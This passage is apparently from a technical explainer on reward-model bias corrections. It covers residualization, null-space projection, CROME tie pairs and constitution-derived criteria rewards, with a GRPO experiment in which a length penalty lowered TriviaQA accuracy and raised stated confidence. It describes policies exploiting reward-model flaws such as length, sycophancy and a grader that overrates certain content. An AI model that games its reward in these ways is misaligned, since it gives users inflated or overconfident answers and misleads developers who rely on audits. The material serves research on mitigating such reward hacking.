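If ρ = 0.5 and the ratings have a reliability of 0.72, about the same as HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings, the coefficient is 0.17. The analyst would still subtract about a third as much as without the ratings.

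Weon and Kang demonstrated the problem using the code solutions and three language-model judges that had shown no overall preference for comments. They selected solutions so that correct ones were more likely to have comments and buggy ones less likely. When comments and correctness coincided completely, residualization lowered the rate at which the judges preferred correct code by 27 to 33 percentage points. The share of score variance that formatting appeared to explain rose from zero to as much as 71 percent. An auditor would have seen strong evidence of formatting bias in judges with no detectable bias. Weon and Kang recommend reporting an adjusted score alongside the original, never in place of it.

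### Zero on the audit distribution

A correction can also fail when the feature really is spurious, because optimization changes the responses. To analyse this, Lamparth and colleagues define the reward's linear reliance on each feature as its coefficient gᵢ in a regression on all the listed features together, fitted on the audit distribution. Their standard correction for feature 1 is

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) − g₁φ₁(x, y)

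On the audit distribution, this sets the coefficient on feature 1 to exactly zero and leaves the others unchanged.

A correction that brings the length coefficient to zero on one set of responses may not do so on another. Suppose a reward depends on length ℓ, in hundreds of words, as 4ℓ − ℓ². Among responses spread evenly around 100 words, the regression slope is 2, so the correction subtracts 2ℓ and brings the slope to zero. Around 300 words, the original slope is −2, and the same correction makes it −4, which doubles the penalty for added length.

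Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy that developers would get from the original reward with the one they would get from the corrected reward:

| True quality | Other spurious features stay the same | Other spurious features shift |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

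They also describe a correction as sensitive to the audit distribution if estimating it on different responses would move it to another cell.

### A worked example

Suppose a reward is the sum of length, confidence and quality, but people care only about quality. Each of the three has mean 0 and variance 1. On the audit distribution, they are uncorrelated. In the reference policy's responses, longer answers hedge more, so length has a correlation of −0.5 with confidence. Longer answers also contain somewhat more useful material, so length has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. Confidence and quality remain uncorrelated.

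If all three are normally distributed and β = 1, reinforcement learning shifts the average of each by its covariance with the reward. Under the original reward, average confidence rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

| Shift from the reference policy | Original reward | After subtracting length |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Quality | +1.3 | +1.0 |

The reward for length had been limiting confidence, because long answers contain more hedging. Subtracting the length reward makes confidence rise twice as much and quality improve less. The audit would still show an improvement, because the correlation between reward and quality on the audit distribution rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

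Part of the loss occurs because the corrected reward varies less, so the same KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, at a KL divergence of 1.0 instead of 1.3. Scaling up the corrected reward to restore a divergence of 1.3 would raise quality by 1.14, still less than the gain with the original reward.

Now suppose longer answers from the reference policy tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.3 between length and quality. The original reward then raises quality by 0.7, and the corrected one by 1.0. The correction now helps, although every result on the audit distribution is unchanged.

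### Why an audit score can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four reference policies whose features have different correlations, while holding the reward, the correction, true quality and the audit distribution fixed. Correcting the reward leads to successful mitigation with one policy, and to contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection with the other three. A score calculated from the audit distribution must be the same in all four cases because its inputs are the same, even if the benchmark measures the quality of every response in the audit perfectly.

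The theorem shows that an audit can mislead, but not how often. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise, optimized policies against them and judged the results with another reward model. The ten models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with those results of 0.75 under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. Audit scores therefore help in choosing a reward model, but they leave considerable room for failures.

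The proof also relies on an audit distribution that differs from the reference policy's output. If the audit uses the reference policy's responses, a developer can weight each one by exp(r/β) to estimate what the optimized policy would do. These estimates become unreliable under strong optimization, when the policy often produces responses that the audit rarely sampled.

A second theorem states that a developer can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the other spurious features in both policies' responses. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, the developer still has to measure true quality and guess which features might shift. The categories can also mislead, because they count any shift in another spurious feature as substitution. In the four-policy proof, the other feature falls, which would be welcome if that feature were unwarranted confidence.

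### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

To test for substitution in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 600 steps of GRPO with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted λ points for every 100 tokens in a response and tested three values of λ, each with four random seeds.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
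| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open-ended) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUC of confidence for predicting correct answers | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The stronger penalty shortened responses by a sixth and left multiple-choice accuracy intact, but the policy answered fewer open-ended questions correctly and became more confident. Training without a penalty did not lower open-ended accuracy or raise confidence. The changes at λ = 8 are statistically significant, although the 95 percent interval for TriviaQA accuracy is wide, from 0.29 to 0.52. Sycophancy, measured by whether the policy abandoned its answer when a user objected, showed no clear trend.

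The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues think the penalty discouraged hedging, which the reward model already scored low. They did not test whether the reward's reliance on confidence increased in the policy's responses, so some of the damage could come from overcorrection.

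The penalty was also larger than the bias seemed to require. Without it, training had lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, and the developers of this reward model had already curated their data to limit length bias. Subtracting an estimated coefficient might do less harm. Lamparth and colleagues recommend applying a fraction of a correction and gradually increasing the fraction to find out whether the full correction is too strong. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the correction is removing something useful, as in the worked example, where quality falls in proportion to the fraction subtracted.

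They also retested the length corrections compared earlier, using best-of-n. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, subtracting the average reward at each length lowered accuracy on math problems from 71.5 to 67.9 percent. When they projected out the length direction instead, the answers selected for general instructions won 46.2 percent of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected model's choices. For the other four reward models, the answers selected after projection won slightly more than half.

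Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting preference-learning biases, and none reported enough to certify success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, counting two from this retest. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy but did not track a stated set of other spurious features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's quality. The missing evidence doesn't mean these corrections failed, and some of the twelve may well have worked.

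### Editing the head and adding training pairs

Developers can also build a correction into the reward model. The simplest way is to edit the scalar head. If p is again the direction of an unwanted feature, the new weight vector is

w′ = w − (p · w)p

The new score h · w′ equals the score from null-space projection with α = 1. Editing the head saves a step when the model runs but has the same weaknesses, and the policy can still optimize for whatever the rest of w rewards.

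*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead introduces CROME, a method that adds training pairs. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse on one quality at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. CROME also combines pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels each pair a tie. Since neither answer is relevant, the reward model should score them equally, whatever their length or style.

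These ties act directly on the prompt-free reward that Mao and colleagues measured, because the loss for a tie is lowest when the two scores are equal. Nobody has to name the spurious features in advance. But the ties can't remove a preference that appears only with certain prompts, such as a bonus for lists in how-to guides. The rewrites may also introduce biases, for example when a language model makes an answer more accurate by making it longer.

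CROME raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.3 percent, with larger gains in safety and reasoning. It also improved best-of-n results and the policies trained on its preferences. The policy results are better evidence than the benchmark because they measure responses after optimization. Ruling out substitution would also require showing that features such as confidence and agreement had not shifted.

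### A reward built only from written criteria

The opposite strategy is to discard the residual and build the reward only from named criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control*, researchers used a language model to turn the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, a document describing how Claude should behave, into 329 criteria. Their experiments used the 89 whose scores varied enough among the responses or that they planned to adjust. A language model scores each response on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores.

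The researchers were going to train three language models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. For each one, they fitted a separate set of weights to rankings that the model itself made, guided by the constitution. On prompts that tested helpfulness and harmfulness, the rewards for Gemma and Qwen agreed with conventional reward models about as often as those models agreed with one another. Agreement was lower for GPT-OSS and on other kinds of prompt. A long enough list of criteria can therefore reproduce much of what reward models have in common, at least in some domains.

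Because the weights are explicit, developers can see an unwanted incentive and change it. The grader scores sycophancy by checking whether a response differs in substance from new responses to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. When the researchers replaced sycophancy's positive weight with a penalty, the trained models became substantially less sensitive to users' stated opinions, even on topics left out of training.

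As with any regression coefficient, the positive weight could reflect a real preference for sycophancy in the rankings or some unlisted quality that accompanies it. If it reflects the unlisted quality, changing the weight could also lower that quality, so the trained policy still needs checking. In separate experiments, the researchers checked whether changing other features had the side effect of making responses more harmful. Shifting the models' political lean had little effect on harmfulness, but increasing the weight on helpfulness made responses both more helpful and more harmful. That is a conflict between two named criteria, which subtracting a spurious feature would not resolve.

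Discarding the residual can remove unwanted preferences. Conventional reward models trained on labels with a deliberate gender bias largely reproduced the bias, while the weighted sum reproduced much less of it. With no criterion that favours one gender, a weighted sum can reproduce the bias only through criteria that happen to correlate with it.

The same restriction excludes good qualities that nobody named as criteria, such as any help a student got from the numbered list in the photosynthesis example. A set of 329 criteria should miss fewer of these qualities than the five HelpSteer ratings, but training on it gives a policy no reward for keeping the ones it misses.

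Unnamed preferences can also return through the grader. If the grader rates mentions of goblins as playful, a criterion for playfulness could recreate OpenAI's goblin problem. The bonus would then count as part of a named criterion and would not show up in the residual. The models in *From Constitutions to Control* had limited opportunity to exploit such flaws, because the researchers fine-tuned them on the highest-scoring response from a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning would let a policy search for new responses that the grader overrates.
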